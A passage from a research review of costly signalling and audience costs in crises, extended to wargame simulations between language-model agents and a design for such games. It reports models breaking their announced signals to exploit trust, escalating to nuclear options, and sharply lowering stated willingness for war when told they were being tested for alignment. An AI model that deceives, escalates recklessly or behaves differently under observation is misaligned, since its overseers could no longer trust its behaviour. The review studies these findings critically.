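A high sunk cost raised credibility by 0.85 points over a free threat, and a high tied-hands cost by 0.46. Quek concludes that all four kinds can work when they are high, but the evidence for installment costs is weaker. A high installment cost was more convincing than a low one, but its advantage over a free threat could be due to chance (p = 0.147). Respondents may have discounted future payments or doubted that X would keep making them.

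A low cost did not help with any of these three kinds. Fearon had suggested that a half-hearted signal might reveal that the sender lacks the resolve for a stronger one. Respondents knew the scale went up to 10, so they may have reasoned this way. The result may also explain the earlier games, where the only payment available was 2. Receivers who ignored a payment of 2 might have noticed a larger one.

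Reducible costs were the exception. In this experiment, X recovered the whole cost if it carried out its threat. A cost of 2 raised credibility by 0.93 points and a cost of 10 raised it by 1.84. Quek suggests that X has an obvious reason to fight when it can recover money, however small the sum, and that people take extra risks to recover a loss. The first suggestion can't be the full explanation, because a tied-hands cost of 2 creates the same incentive. In both cases, the signal leaves X 2 worse off if it backs down.

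The survey's wording probably explains part of the difference. The kind of cost shouldn't matter when the cost is zero, but costless threats scored 3.11 when described in the language of reducible costs and 4.45 in the language of tied hands. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost of any kind except reducible. At a cost of 10, the two kinds scored almost the same, so reducible costs showed the biggest improvement partly because they started from the lowest score. The survey is better evidence that observers notice large costs than that one kind of cost works better than another.

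### Politicians and foreign publics

*Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon 2018) reports a survey experiment on the Israeli public and on members of the Israeli parliament, who are closer to the people who read signals in real crises. Both sunk costs and tied hands made a threatening leader seem more resolute to both groups. But the politicians differed in how credible they found the same signal, and these differences were more closely related to their general outlook on foreign policy than to their military or political experience. The base game, by contrast, assumes that all challengers with the same payoffs read a signal the same way.

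A threat that ties a leader's hands will convince a target only if the target also sees that the leader would suffer for backing down. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested this in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary* with 1,404 Americans in October 2025. Respondents read about a hypothetical dispute in 2035 over an American military base in a foreign country. The leader of a neighbouring rival either threatened to remove the base by force or made no threat, and took no military action in either case. Respondents then judged whether that leader's own people would approve.

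Respondents expected approval to be 28.6 percentage points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. The expected drop was 27.1 points for a democracy and 30.0 for a dictatorship, which is not a significant difference. Before respondents knew how the story ended, the threat also made them more likely to expect an attack, by 21.8 points for a democracy and 23.7 for a dictatorship. These results agree with the historical studies that found no general democratic advantage in making threats.

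The experiment only partly supports Takei and colleagues' inference that leaders of both kinds of regime can tie their hands effectively. Respondents may have expected an attack after a threat for reasons unrelated to the leader's domestic audience, such as the country's reputation abroad. The 28.6 points may also combine inconsistency and belligerence costs. Takei and colleagues consider that distinction unimportant for their question, but it matters for lock-in. They also told respondents to think about the rival's public, which a real leader might never do.

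### Threats that a machine would carry out

A leader could also try to commit by handing the decision to a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) examined this in *Out of the Loop* with a story set in 2030, in which Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. In September 2023, 800 British adults read a version that didn't mention a nuclear response, then a second with an explicit nuclear threat. In the second version, half read that President Putin would make the final decision, while the rest read that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the forbidden action.

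The explicit threats were more convincing than the vague one. The share of respondents who thought nuclear use was likely if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. When a machine would decide instead of Putin, respondents put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher on average, and 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9%.

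That study was the easiest test because it told respondents that a computer would have the final say. Schwartz and Horowitz left this statement out of a second study, of about 1,060 British adults, and a third study, of 117 members of the British parliament. They found some support for the advantage of automation in all three studies but describe the evidence as "somewhat inconsistent", so the 12.3 points shouldn't be treated as the typical effect.

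Respondents also learned from the story that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real adversary would have to verify this for itself.

Members of the public, though not the politicians, thought automation made an accidental launch more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that this fear might make the threat more effective, since nuclear brinkmanship works by raising the perceived risk. But a target gains from complying only if compliance lowers the risk. Suppose automation raised the chance of a nuclear strike from 50% to 62% if NATO crossed the line, and from 2% to 14% if it didn't. Compliance would still lower the risk by 48 points, so NATO would have no more reason to hold back than before.

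### How imperfect readers change the equilibria

How far people departed from Bayes' rule varied across these experiments, from not updating in response to a small sunk cost to updating by roughly the right amount after a challenge in Tingley and Wang's game. The results also suggest two kinds of error, and the base game shows why the difference matters.

In the first kind, everyone updates too little. Suppose a high-resolve defender incurs the separating sunk cost of 40, which should raise the challenger's belief from 40% to 100%. If the challenger makes only three-quarters of that update, its belief stops at 85%. It attacks because it would need a belief of 6/7, about 86%, to stay out. The defender has then borne the cost of the signal and still has to fight a war worth 20, so it would do better not to signal. A modest error removes the whole benefit of the signal because the challenger's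 decision depends on a threshold.

In the second kind, some challengers ignore the signal and the rest read it correctly. If one in three ignores it, a separating equilibrium still exists. The low-resolve defender gains less from imitation, so the lowest signal cost that separates the types falls from 40 to about 27. War occurs whenever a high-resolve defender meets a challenger who ignores the signal, which happens 13% of the time, and the defender's expected payoff falls from 24 to about 19.

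With an audience cost of 15, the challenger only needs to understand that any defender that makes the threat is locked in, whatever its type. If one challenger in three misses this and attacks, war occurs in 33% of cases, because even low-resolve defenders now fight. The defender's expected payoff is still about 43, so it would choose tied hands over the sunk cost. The challengers that misread the threat get −10 from a war they would have avoided if they had understood it, whereas the undeterrable challengers described earlier preferred war to staying out.

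## What do simulated crises between AI models contain, and what do they leave out?

Since 2024, researchers have also studied simulated crises in which every player is an AI language model. A program describes the situation in words, and the model replies with a choice and usually its reasons. Researchers can read these reasons and repeat the games at low cost.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues ran an early simulation in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024). Eight agents led invented nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. The models tended to escalate unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models'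 answers could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted with the details of the scenario. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), Elbaum and Panter rebuilt Rivera's game with a single small model, Mistral-7B. They cut its average escalation score by 48% by making its output less random, and by 57% with an instruction of under fifty words that told each agent to write down de-escalation strategies before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict off-the-shelf models in national security are premature, but results from one small model are weak evidence for that.

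### Payne's nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the fullest simulation of a two-sided crisis. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself. The two fictional states resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has more nuclear weapons, and State Beta has the larger army. The stakes vary across seven scenarios, which include a race for mineral deposits and a threat to overthrow the government.

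On each turn, an agent assesses the situation and forecasts its opponent's next action. It then announces an action as its signal and chooses its real action, which can be different. Both sides choose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options: eight concessions, a return to pre-crisis positions, 11 steps of diplomatic, economic and conventional pressure, and ten nuclear steps. The options have values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the agents see only verbal descriptions.

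The score measures territory. The side that chooses the higher option gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points wins the game outright. Nuclear-level actions also carry a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that raises the action by one to three steps. Only the side that has the accident knows that the extra escalation was unintended.

| Model | Action matched signal | Action exceeded signal | Action fell short | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
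|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.)

### How honest were the signals?

Payne counts an action as matching its signal if the two are within 50 points on the ladder. This test is loose at the bottom of the ladder and strict at the top. A state could announce limited sanctions (20), launch artillery and air strikes (60), and still count as matching its signal. It would not count as matching if it announced a nuclear test (250) and instead threatened the opponent's forces with nuclear attack (350), which is the next step up.

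One of Payne's main findings is that Claude built trust when stakes were low and exploited it when they were high. Claude matched its signal in 84% of actions below 200 points, but went further than it had signaled in 60% of actions above 500. These percentages exaggerate the contrast, though Claude may well have behaved as Payne describes. The low steps on the ladder are so close together that matching is easy there. Payne also sorts the cases by the action taken, and few possible signals are higher than an action near the top of the ladder, so most mismatches there will be escalations.

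Accidents may inflate the figures too. Payne lists GPT-5.2's most dramatic move as a signal of 725 followed by an action of 1,000, but the model had chosen 725 and an accident raised it to 1,000. The tournament had 46 accidents, and Payne's sample sizes imply that actions exceeded signals about 105 times. If the match rates include accidents, as many as four in ten of these apparent deceptions could have been unintended.

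### What deadlines changed

Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline and won three-quarters of the games with one. Its average action rose from 78 without a deadline, roughly a full-scale conventional assault, to 200 with one, beyond the forward deployment of nuclear weapons, while Claude's average barely changed.

The theory gives a reason to expect that knowing when the game ends will have some effect, because a reputation is of no use after the last turn. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) found a similar pattern in a simpler game, where two agents choose in each period whether to attack. War broke out in 65% of games when the agents didn't know how long the game would last, and in all 80 games when they knew it would last ten periods.

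However, the scenarios with deadlines also describe more desperate situations. One includes a warning that the side that hesitates faces annihilation, and in another, leaders are told to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. Payne acknowledges that the effects of the deadline and the desperation can't be fully separated. Payne also suggests that training on human feedback made GPT-5.2 restrained until defeat was imminent, but has no access to the training details that could confirm this.

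Newer models have since replaced all three that Payne tested. By September 2026, Chupilkin was using GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). The win rates above therefore describe only the three older models, but the limits of the design would apply to any model that played the game.

### Why did no one concede?

No model chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. Payne calls this "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make capitulation hard to learn, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

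The rules are a simpler explanation. In the base game, a defender that yields ends the dispute and avoids a war, but in Payne's game a partial concession gives up territory without ending the crisis. Only complete surrender stops the fighting, and the sides have no way to settle by agreeing on a division. War wears down each side's forces, but only territory counts toward the score. A player trying to win would rarely have reason to concede, however low its resolve, so the finding is weak evidence about whether these models would accept a reasonable settlement.

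### Resolve without types

Payne's leader profiles describe resolve in words. Alpha's president is cautious and moderately tolerant of risk, while Beta's premier is unpredictable and highly tolerant of it. Each side also reads an intelligence report about the other leader. But Payne uses the same profiles in every game instead of drawing each leader's resolve from a set of types with known probabilities, and doesn't specify the value of territory or war to either side. Capability is hardly secret either, because each turn's briefing gives estimates of both sides' fighting power.

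As a result, there is no correct belief to compare the agents' beliefs with. Opponents rated GPT-5.2's resolve as highly credible 43% of the time in games without a deadline and 67% of the time in games with one. The increase makes sense, since GPT-5.2 had started carrying out its threats. But we can't tell whether opponents updated too much or too little, whereas Tingley and Wang could tell this about their students.

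Each model does have its own disposition, which its opponent has to discover. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, tried to measure such dispositions. Eight models played six parties to a dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, and Adl and Williams inferred from the choices how much weight each model seemed to give to material gain, norms, keeping commitments and other motives. These estimates could help a researcher describe a model's usual resolve, but they don't give the players a prior to update, because they are made after the games end.

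Accidents are the only hidden fact in Payne's game whose odds are stated. Payne criticises the agents for treating their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, but that may often have been the better guess. Suppose one in ten nuclear-level actions is an accident, and a player deliberately exceeds its signal in a fifth of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an action exceeding the signal was an accident is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 36%. To show that the agents were biased, Payne would need to compare their judgements with a figure like this.

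No agent ever told its opponent that an escalation had been accidental. Payne wonders whether the models were keeping their opponents guessing or were just poor communicators. Such a message might also have been useless, because it would have been cheap talk.

### Free signals that may arrive too late

Sending a signal in Payne's game uses no resources, and breaking it forfeits no territory or troops and affects only the sender's reputation. The opponent sees a record of the last five turns, plus a longer memory of major betrayals that fades by about 15% a turn. The signals are therefore cheap talk in a repeated game, as in Sartori's model of diplomacy, and the agents cannot attach a sunk cost to them or tie their own hands.

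Payne nevertheless reports support for Schelling's ideas about commitment. Agents reasoned explicitly about commitment, which Claude did in 85% of games, and considered their own credibility. This shows that the models can apply the vocabulary of commitment. But no agent in this game can commit itself in Schelling's sense, because it keeps all 30 options whatever it has promised.

Payne's paper is also unclear about when the opponent sees a signal. In one appendix, Payne describes signals as the only way to communicate within a turn, and writes that opponents must decide whether to trust them before seeing what the sender does. In another, Payne writes that neither side sees the other's signal until the following turn. The published sequence for resolving a turn fits the second account, which could be checked against the public code.

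If the second account is right, an opponent sees each signal at the same time as the action it announced, too late for the signal to deter or deceive anyone on that turn. A mismatch between signal and action can still affect what the opponent expects later, but it doesn't show that a bluff worked. For example, Gemini couldn't have seen GPT-5.2's signal of 725 before the strike, so any surprise came from GPT-5.2's earlier restraint.

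Agents in Chupilkin's two-player game also had to wait until a later period to read each other's messages. Letting them exchange these free public messages reduced the share of games that ended in war from 65% to 42.5%. The reported timing of the wars implies that all but one of the 34 wars in the version with messages began in the first period, before the agents could read any, and the version without messages had almost no later wars to prevent. Chupilkin attributes the drop to signalling and reciprocity, but it must come almost entirely from the agents knowing that they could communicate, or from the wording that told them so, rather than from anything they read.

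### Did threats fail, or did the score reward fighting?

Conditional threats, of the form "if you do this, we will do that", suffer less from the delay because they can apply to later turns. Payne counted 285 of them and found that the opponent de-escalated on the next turn 27% of the time. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats, so the figure mostly reflects that model's threats. Payne gives no comparable rate for turns without a threat, so we can't tell whether threats made de-escalation more or less likely.

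Nuclear-level actions did no better. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of them, and Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The scoring makes this hard to interpret, because threats also count as moves up the escalation ladder. A state that threatens its opponent's forces with nuclear attack scores 350 and takes territory from an opponent that chose anything lower, whether or not the opponent believes the threat. In the base game, a challenger that heeds a threat avoids a war and loses nothing it already had. In the simulation, a player that holds back loses territory, so it has good reason to match even a threat it fully believes.

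Payne also argues that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict. The main evidence is the single game between two copies of Claude, which ended in seven turns. The two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high credibility, but their game lasted the full 40 turns and never escalated past a warning that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Two games with opposite results can't establish the effect of credibility, particularly when the players also differed in aggressiveness.

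### Leaders with no one to answer to

Payne describes Alpha's president as image-conscious and Beta's premier as protective of his prestige. The agents built on these descriptions. In one game, Claude described GPT-5.2's leadership as "trapped by domestic constraints", and in another GPT-5.2 cited the risk of a coup. But the game contains no voters, party bosses or generals who can act, and no leader can lose office. Each agent writes a public statement every turn, but only its opponent can respond.

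Some scenarios do describe a penalty for weakness. In one, three allies will reconsider their security commitments if the leader backs down. But a leader who gives way seems to lose just as much without having made a threat, so this isn't an audience cost. The warning may discourage retreat, but it gives an opponent no extra reason to believe a public threat. Payne's results therefore can't show whether public threats are more credible than private ones, or whether leaders who are easier to remove make more believable threats.

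### Tests with a single decision

Other researchers ask a model for one decision at a time, which lets them repeat each question more often. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They turned the 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the decision-maker's country and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

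In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. They chose one of the two nuclear options in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (GLM, another Chinese model) of their answers. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers.

Payne reports a much higher rate, with 95% of games reaching the level of a tactical nuclear strike, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Much of the difference comes from counting games instead of decisions. Of the roughly 650 decisions in Payne's tournament, 28 were at or above that level and were followed by another turn. Even if both players' last moves in all 21 games were also at that level, the total would be 70, or about 11% of decisions. Payne's agents probably did use nuclear weapons more readily than the benchmark's, but the gap is much smaller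 than the one between the headline figures.

The benchmark also shows how much a model's answers can vary when only the order of the options changes. All five answers agreed for only 43% of escalation prompts, and for 24% the same model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. This complicates tests of bluffing theories, because an unstable model might bluff only some of the time, as in a semi-separating equilibrium, but for no strategic reason. Its behaviour would support the theory only if the rate of bluffing changed with the payoffs in the predicted direction.

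The choice of country also affects what models recommend. The average share of nuclear options was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, since the models often cited each country's stated policies. The language of the prompt can also have an effect. Some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026). A simulation that uses real countries therefore brings in assumptions about their resolve that the researcher didn't set.

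Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the options in their benchmark leave out private signalling and conditional negotiation. The benchmark also has no opponent to respond, so it can measure willingness to escalate but not whether anyone would believe a threat.

Chupilkin's September study includes something closer to an audience. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100, based on descriptions that varied in five ways, including whether domestic support was low or high. High support raised willingness by 0.60 standard deviations, about half the effect of a high chance of success. The ratings therefore respond to domestic support when a prompt mentions it, but this is support for starting a war, which is closer to the belligerence cost than to a penalty for abandoning a threat.

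Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the models they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and the effect of domestic support halved to 0.30 standard deviations. An audience's measured influence on these models could therefore be quite different depending on whether the prompt sounds like a safety test.

### Private types and audiences in other simulations

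In the paper on two-player games, Chupilkin lists asymmetric information and domestic audience costs among the features researchers could add. No one seems to have published a simulation of a crisis between states that draws the players' types from a known distribution or lets an audience remove a leader. Simulations of other settings include some related features. *PoliticalSim* (2026) uses language-model agents to simulate elections and legislatures in seven countries. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) keeps private and public facts strictly separate, but its crises are public-relations problems for companies. In *Age of LLM* (2026), two models negotiate and fight on a map partly hidden from each, so they must act without full information about the opponent's forces.

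The closest match to the theory is an abstract bluffing game in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). Each agent receives a private number from one to six, all equally likely, and claims to have that number or a higher one. The opponent can challenge the claim, gaining 4 points if it was a bluff and losing 2 if it was honest. In the equilibrium, a third of the claims that are worth challenging are bluffs, which leaves the challenger indifferent because ⅓ × 4 = ⅔ × 2. Agents with a number of three or less bluff two-thirds of the time. This gives researchers an exact bluffing rate to compare with the models' behaviour, which Payne's game can't provide.

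The first version of the paper got its benchmark for bluffing wrong because it calculated the rate from payoffs that differed from those in the game the models played. In that game, a player who followed the strategy behind the calculated rate could have lost about one point per round to an opponent who exploited it.

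## How can private information, signal costs and an audience be added to a simulation?

Testing the theory on language-model agents requires a game with exact payoffs and hidden facts whose odds are stated. The base game has both, and its solutions are known, so it is a good starting point. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes games between agents by their players, strategies, payoffs and information. Payne's nuclear simulation already has detailed players and a long list of strategies, so a researcher adapting it would mainly need to work on payoffs and information.

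### The base game as a program

The program below runs one round. The function `ask` sends an agent the public rules and the facts listed in the brackets and returns the agent's choice.

```
# Public rules, sent to both players:
#   the odds of each type, all payoffs, the price of each signal,
#   and the accuracy of the intelligence report

resolve  = draw(high: 0.4, low: 0.6)
value_D  = 100 if resolve == high else 40
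value_C  = 60
win_D    = 0.5                    # defender's chance of winning a war
report   = resolve with probability accuracy, else the other type

signal    = ask(defender, value_D)
paid      = signal.sunk_cost      # deducted now, never returned
liability = signal.audience_cost  # owed only after a retreat

attack = ask(challenger, value_C, report, signal)
if not attack:
    score(challenger: 0, defender: value_D - paid)
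else:
    fight = ask(defender, value_D, signal, attack)
    if fight:
        score(challenger: (1 - win_D) * value_C - 40,
              defender:   win_D * value_D - 30 - paid)
    else:
        score(challenger: value_C, defender: -paid - liability)
```

The agents make only three choices. The program draws the types, keeps the accounts and works out the result. Many wargames use a language model as umpire, but here a language model could only add mistakes, because ordinary arithmetic gives the exact payoffs.

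The program scores a war at its average value instead of drawing a winner. If it drew a winner, a high-resolve defender would end with 70 after a victory and −30 after a defeat, which average to the 20 in the base game. The draw would not affect a player that maximizes its average score, but it would add noise, and some models may respond differently to a gamble than to a fixed sum.

### Drawing resolve and capability

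The program has to draw the types itself because language models are bad at making random choices with set probabilities. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o, now an old model, to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. Five other families of models also chose certain numbers too often. A model asked to pick the defender's resolve with a 40% chance of high would probably pick low every time, and the challenger's 40% belief would then be wrong.

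Bluffing raises the same difficulty, since a low-resolve defender may need to bluff in only some games. Jang and colleagues found that a model that can't sample from a distribution can usually describe it. On average, 52% of the probability was misplaced when the model gave one answer per call, but only 3% when it listed all the probabilities at once. The program could therefore ask the defender for its probability of sending each signal, then draw one at random using those probabilities. This changes the task a little, because being asked for probabilities may prompt an agent to consider mixing when it otherwise wouldn't, so it would be sensible to run some games each way.

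Simulating capability requires a second random draw. Suppose each side is strong or weak with equal probability, and the defender wins 50% of wars between evenly matched sides, 65% if only the defender is strong and 35% if only the challenger is.

| Defender's chance of winning | War is worth, to the challenger | To a high-resolve defender | To a low-resolve defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | −1 | 5 | −16 |
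| 50% | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| 65% | −19 | 35 | −4 |

With these numbers, the high-resolve defender always prefers war to yielding and the low-resolve defender never does, so capability affects how bad a war would be but not who would fight. With a wider spread in capability, resolve and capability would both determine who fights, because a low-resolve defender with an 80% chance of winning would also fight.

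Each agent should see its own value and strength, and the odds of each value and strength its opponent might have. Each also needs to know that the other has the same public rules, because the equilibrium depends on what each side thinks the other believes. The simulation should draw one side's value and strength independently of the other's. If strong challengers tended to meet strong defenders, a challenger could infer something about its opponent from its own strength, and the rules would have to give the odds of every combination.

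Keeping information private mostly requires tracking what each side knows. *Crisis-Bench* starts from a fixed file of true facts and keeps two histories of events, a complete one for the company and a public one. A crisis game would need a public history and a private history for each side, and the program would build each side's prompts from the public history and that side's private one. When one model plays both sides, it needs a separate conversation for each. An agent's written reasoning should also stay private, since it will often mention the agent's type.

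### Why a character sketch is no substitute

Describing a leader as "cautious", as Payne did, is easier than working out payoffs, but without payoffs nobody can calculate whether that leader should fight or what the opponent should believe.

A persona sketch may also produce the behaviour directly. In a game about a race to develop AI, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave models six personas with different attitudes to risk. Switching from the most cautious persona to the least cautious raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, scores on a paid test of risk preference had almost no relation to how they later played. The paper concludes that a risk persona works as "a strong policy prompt" and that its effect isn't evidence of a stable preference in the model. If a researcher tells an agent to take risks and it does,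 the researcher learns little about bargaining.

The same persona sketch can also produce different preferences in different games. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, wrote 24 personas with different priorities and inferred from the models' choices how much weight each gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. The choices usually reflected the persona's broad priorities, but the weights varied with the model and the game. Preferences measured by standard questionnaires did not consistently predict play. *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?* (2025) also found that models produced inconsistent strategies from the same persona when they planned directly from its description.

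A model told that war is worth 20 may still refuse to fight because its training discourages violence. But with numerical payoffs, the researcher can measure how far the model's choices depart from them, which is impossible when the payoffs are replaced by a biographical sketch of the leader. Sketches can still make a scenario more realistic, as long as both types of defender get the same one. Otherwise, differences between the sketches also affect the defender's resolve, by an amount the researcher hasn't measured.

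### Intelligence reports with known accuracy

Payne gives each side a written assessment of its rival, with a confidence rating such as "Moderate with significant gaps". A player can't tell from that phrase how much to revise its beliefs. *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) describes the usual mathematical treatment, in which the program draws types from probabilities that everyone knows and each player then sees a noisy version of the truth.

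In the base game, a report with 80% accuracy identifies the defender's type correctly 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a report of high resolve multiplies the odds of high resolve by 0.8/0.2, or 4. This raises the odds from 40 to 60 to 160 to 60, so the challenger's belief that the defender has high resolve rises to about 73%. The challenger stays out only if that belief is at least 6/7, or about 86%, so a single report would have to be at least 90% accurate to deter it.

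The defender should know that the report exists and how accurate it is, but not what it contains. A low-resolve defender that could read the report would bluff only when it wrongly listed the defender's resolve as "high". Reports on capability can work the same way, with "strong" and "weak" in place of "high" and "low".

### Charging for signals

Sawada and colleagues write the two kinds of cost as a single term at the end of the defender's payoff. Let *a* be 1 if the challenger attacks and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be 1 if the defender fights. A signal of size *s* then lowers the defender's payoff by

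*s* if it is a sunk cost, and *a*(1 − *b*)*s* if it is an audience cost.

The program records these costs as `paid` and `liability`, and the liability applies only if the challenger attacks and the defender yields. Both must be in the same units as the prize and count towards the score that the agent has to maximise. If the agent drew on a separate budget that it couldn't use for anything else, its signals would be costless.

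The known solutions of the base game suggest which prices to try:

| Signal | Deducted at once | Owed after a retreat | Predicted effect in the base game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free statement | 0 | 0 | None |
| Small exercise | 20 | 0 | Some low-resolve defenders bluff |
| Large exercise | 40 | 0 | Only high-resolve defenders pay |
| Mild public threat | 0 | 5 | Some low-resolve defenders bluff |
| Strong public threat | 0 | 15 | Both types threaten, and both would fight |

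Each experiment should at first offer only silence, a free statement and one costly signal. With the full menu, when every challenger can be deterred, the strong threat protects both types at no cost, so a good player would always choose it and the researcher would learn nothing about exercises. The full menu can be added later to test whether agents find the best option.

Quek's other two kinds of cost need only one line of code each. For a reducible cost, the program returns part of `paid` if war breaks out, and for an installment cost, it makes a new deduction every round. To reproduce Fearon's war of attrition, the program would let both sides repeatedly choose to attack, wait or back down, and would increase each side's liability at every step.

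The program must show the challenger the signal before asking it to choose. Payne's game apparently doesn't do this. This error is easy to check for by searching the challenger's prompt for the signal.

### One round from start to finish

Suppose the defender can make the mild public threat, which has an audience cost of 5, and there is no intelligence report. High-resolve defenders always make the threat, low-resolve defenders make it a quarter of the time, and the challenger knows this.

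| Step | What happens | Accounts and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Draw | The program draws a low-resolve defender | The defender sees that the prize is worth 40 to it; the challenger's belief in high resolve is 40% |
| Signal | The defender publicly promises to fight | Liability is 5, and nothing is deducted |
| Update | The challenger reads the threat | Its belief rises to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25), or about 73% |
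| Attack | Attacking is worth 60 − 70 × 0.73, or about 9, and staying out is worth 0 | The challenger attacks |
| Response | Fighting is worth −10 and yielding is worth −5 | The defender yields, and the liability falls due |
| Score | The challenger takes the prize | Challenger 60, defender −5 |

If the program had drawn a high-resolve defender, the first four steps would have looked the same to the challenger. The defender would then have fought, leaving the challenger with −10 and the defender with 20, and the liability would have lapsed.

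The threat nearly doubled the challenger's belief that the defender had high resolve, but it didn't change the challenger's choice. In 100 games, on average, 40 high-resolve and 15 low-resolve defenders would make the threat. The challenger would attack all 55 of them and the 45 that stayed silent, resulting in 40 wars, the same number as without signals. A researcher who recorded only the number of wars would conclude that the agents had ignored the signal.

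This isn't an equilibrium, because a low-resolve defender that is always attacked would do better not to bluff. Real agents may still play this way, so the program should handle any rate of bluffing.

An intelligence report with 80% accuracy can change the outcome. After the threat, a report of high resolve raises the challenger's belief that the defender is resolved from 73% to about 91%, and the challenger stays out. A report of low resolve brings the belief back down to exactly 40%, because the report and the threat carry equal weight in opposite directions, and the challenger attacks. Wars per 100 games would fall from 40 to 8 if defenders kept bluffing at the same rate. But better intelligence would probably encourage some low-resolve defenders to bluff more, because bluffing would now gain them 4 on average. One bluffer in five would benefit from a mistaken report and keep a prize worth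 40, while the other four would each lose 5.

### When has a leader backed down?

The program above needs no definition of backing down, because the defender can only fight or yield. Backing down is harder to define when leaders write free text. A leader might write that an attack "would have the gravest consequences" and then respond to one with sanctions, which may or may not count as backing down.

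Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, handled free text by having agents choose from a short list of actions and then write a message to match. In their debates, an agent chose to argue from logic, character or emotion. A separate model identified the instructed style in 75 of 100 messages, so a program that inferred the action from the text alone would have been wrong in a quarter of cases.

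A crisis game can avoid most of these errors by asking the sender to fill in a short form with each message. The form would record whether the message is public, what event would trigger a response, what the response would be and by when it would come. The program can then use this definition:

*A leader backs down if it has made a public threat, the triggering event happens, and the leader does not carry out the stated response by the deadline.*

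Before publishing the message, the program would show the sender the completed form and the penalty for backing down, and the sender would have to confirm. The opponent would receive both the form and the text. A private threat would go only to the opponent and carry no such penalty.

Some cases still need a ruling in advance. If a leader threatens war but imposes sanctions instead, the program could apply all of the liability or only part of it. A vague threat could carry a smaller liability than a specific one, which would fit Trager and Vavreck's finding that voters punished vague threats less. If a leader repeats a threat, the program should probably keep the larger liability rather than add the two, or an agent that often repeats its threats could accidentally commit itself to carrying them out. None of these rulings is obviously right, but each can change the result, so the players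 need to know them.

Sometimes a researcher will want agents to write freely, with another model judging whether the leader backed down. Errors by the judge then weaken the commitment. Suppose the judge misses a share *e* of real retreats and wrongly reports a retreat in a share *f* of cases where the leader fought. An audience cost of 15 now lowers the average payoff from yielding by 15(1 − *e*) and the payoff from fighting by 15*f*. The low-resolve defender prefers to fight only if

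15(1 − *e* − *f*) > 10,

so the two error rates must add up to less than one-third. With both at 25%, the audience cost of 15 would have the same effect on this choice as one of 7.5, and the defender would go back to bluffing. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that audience costs don't work on language models.

### A fixed penalty, a survey rule or an audience of agents

The simplest way to model an audience is the program's fixed penalty for retreating. It makes the game solvable, and the researcher can raise it from 5 to 15 to see whether agents switch from bluffing to committing themselves. But a fixed penalty assumes that someone will punish every retreat, and one of the main disputes in the field is whether anyone would.

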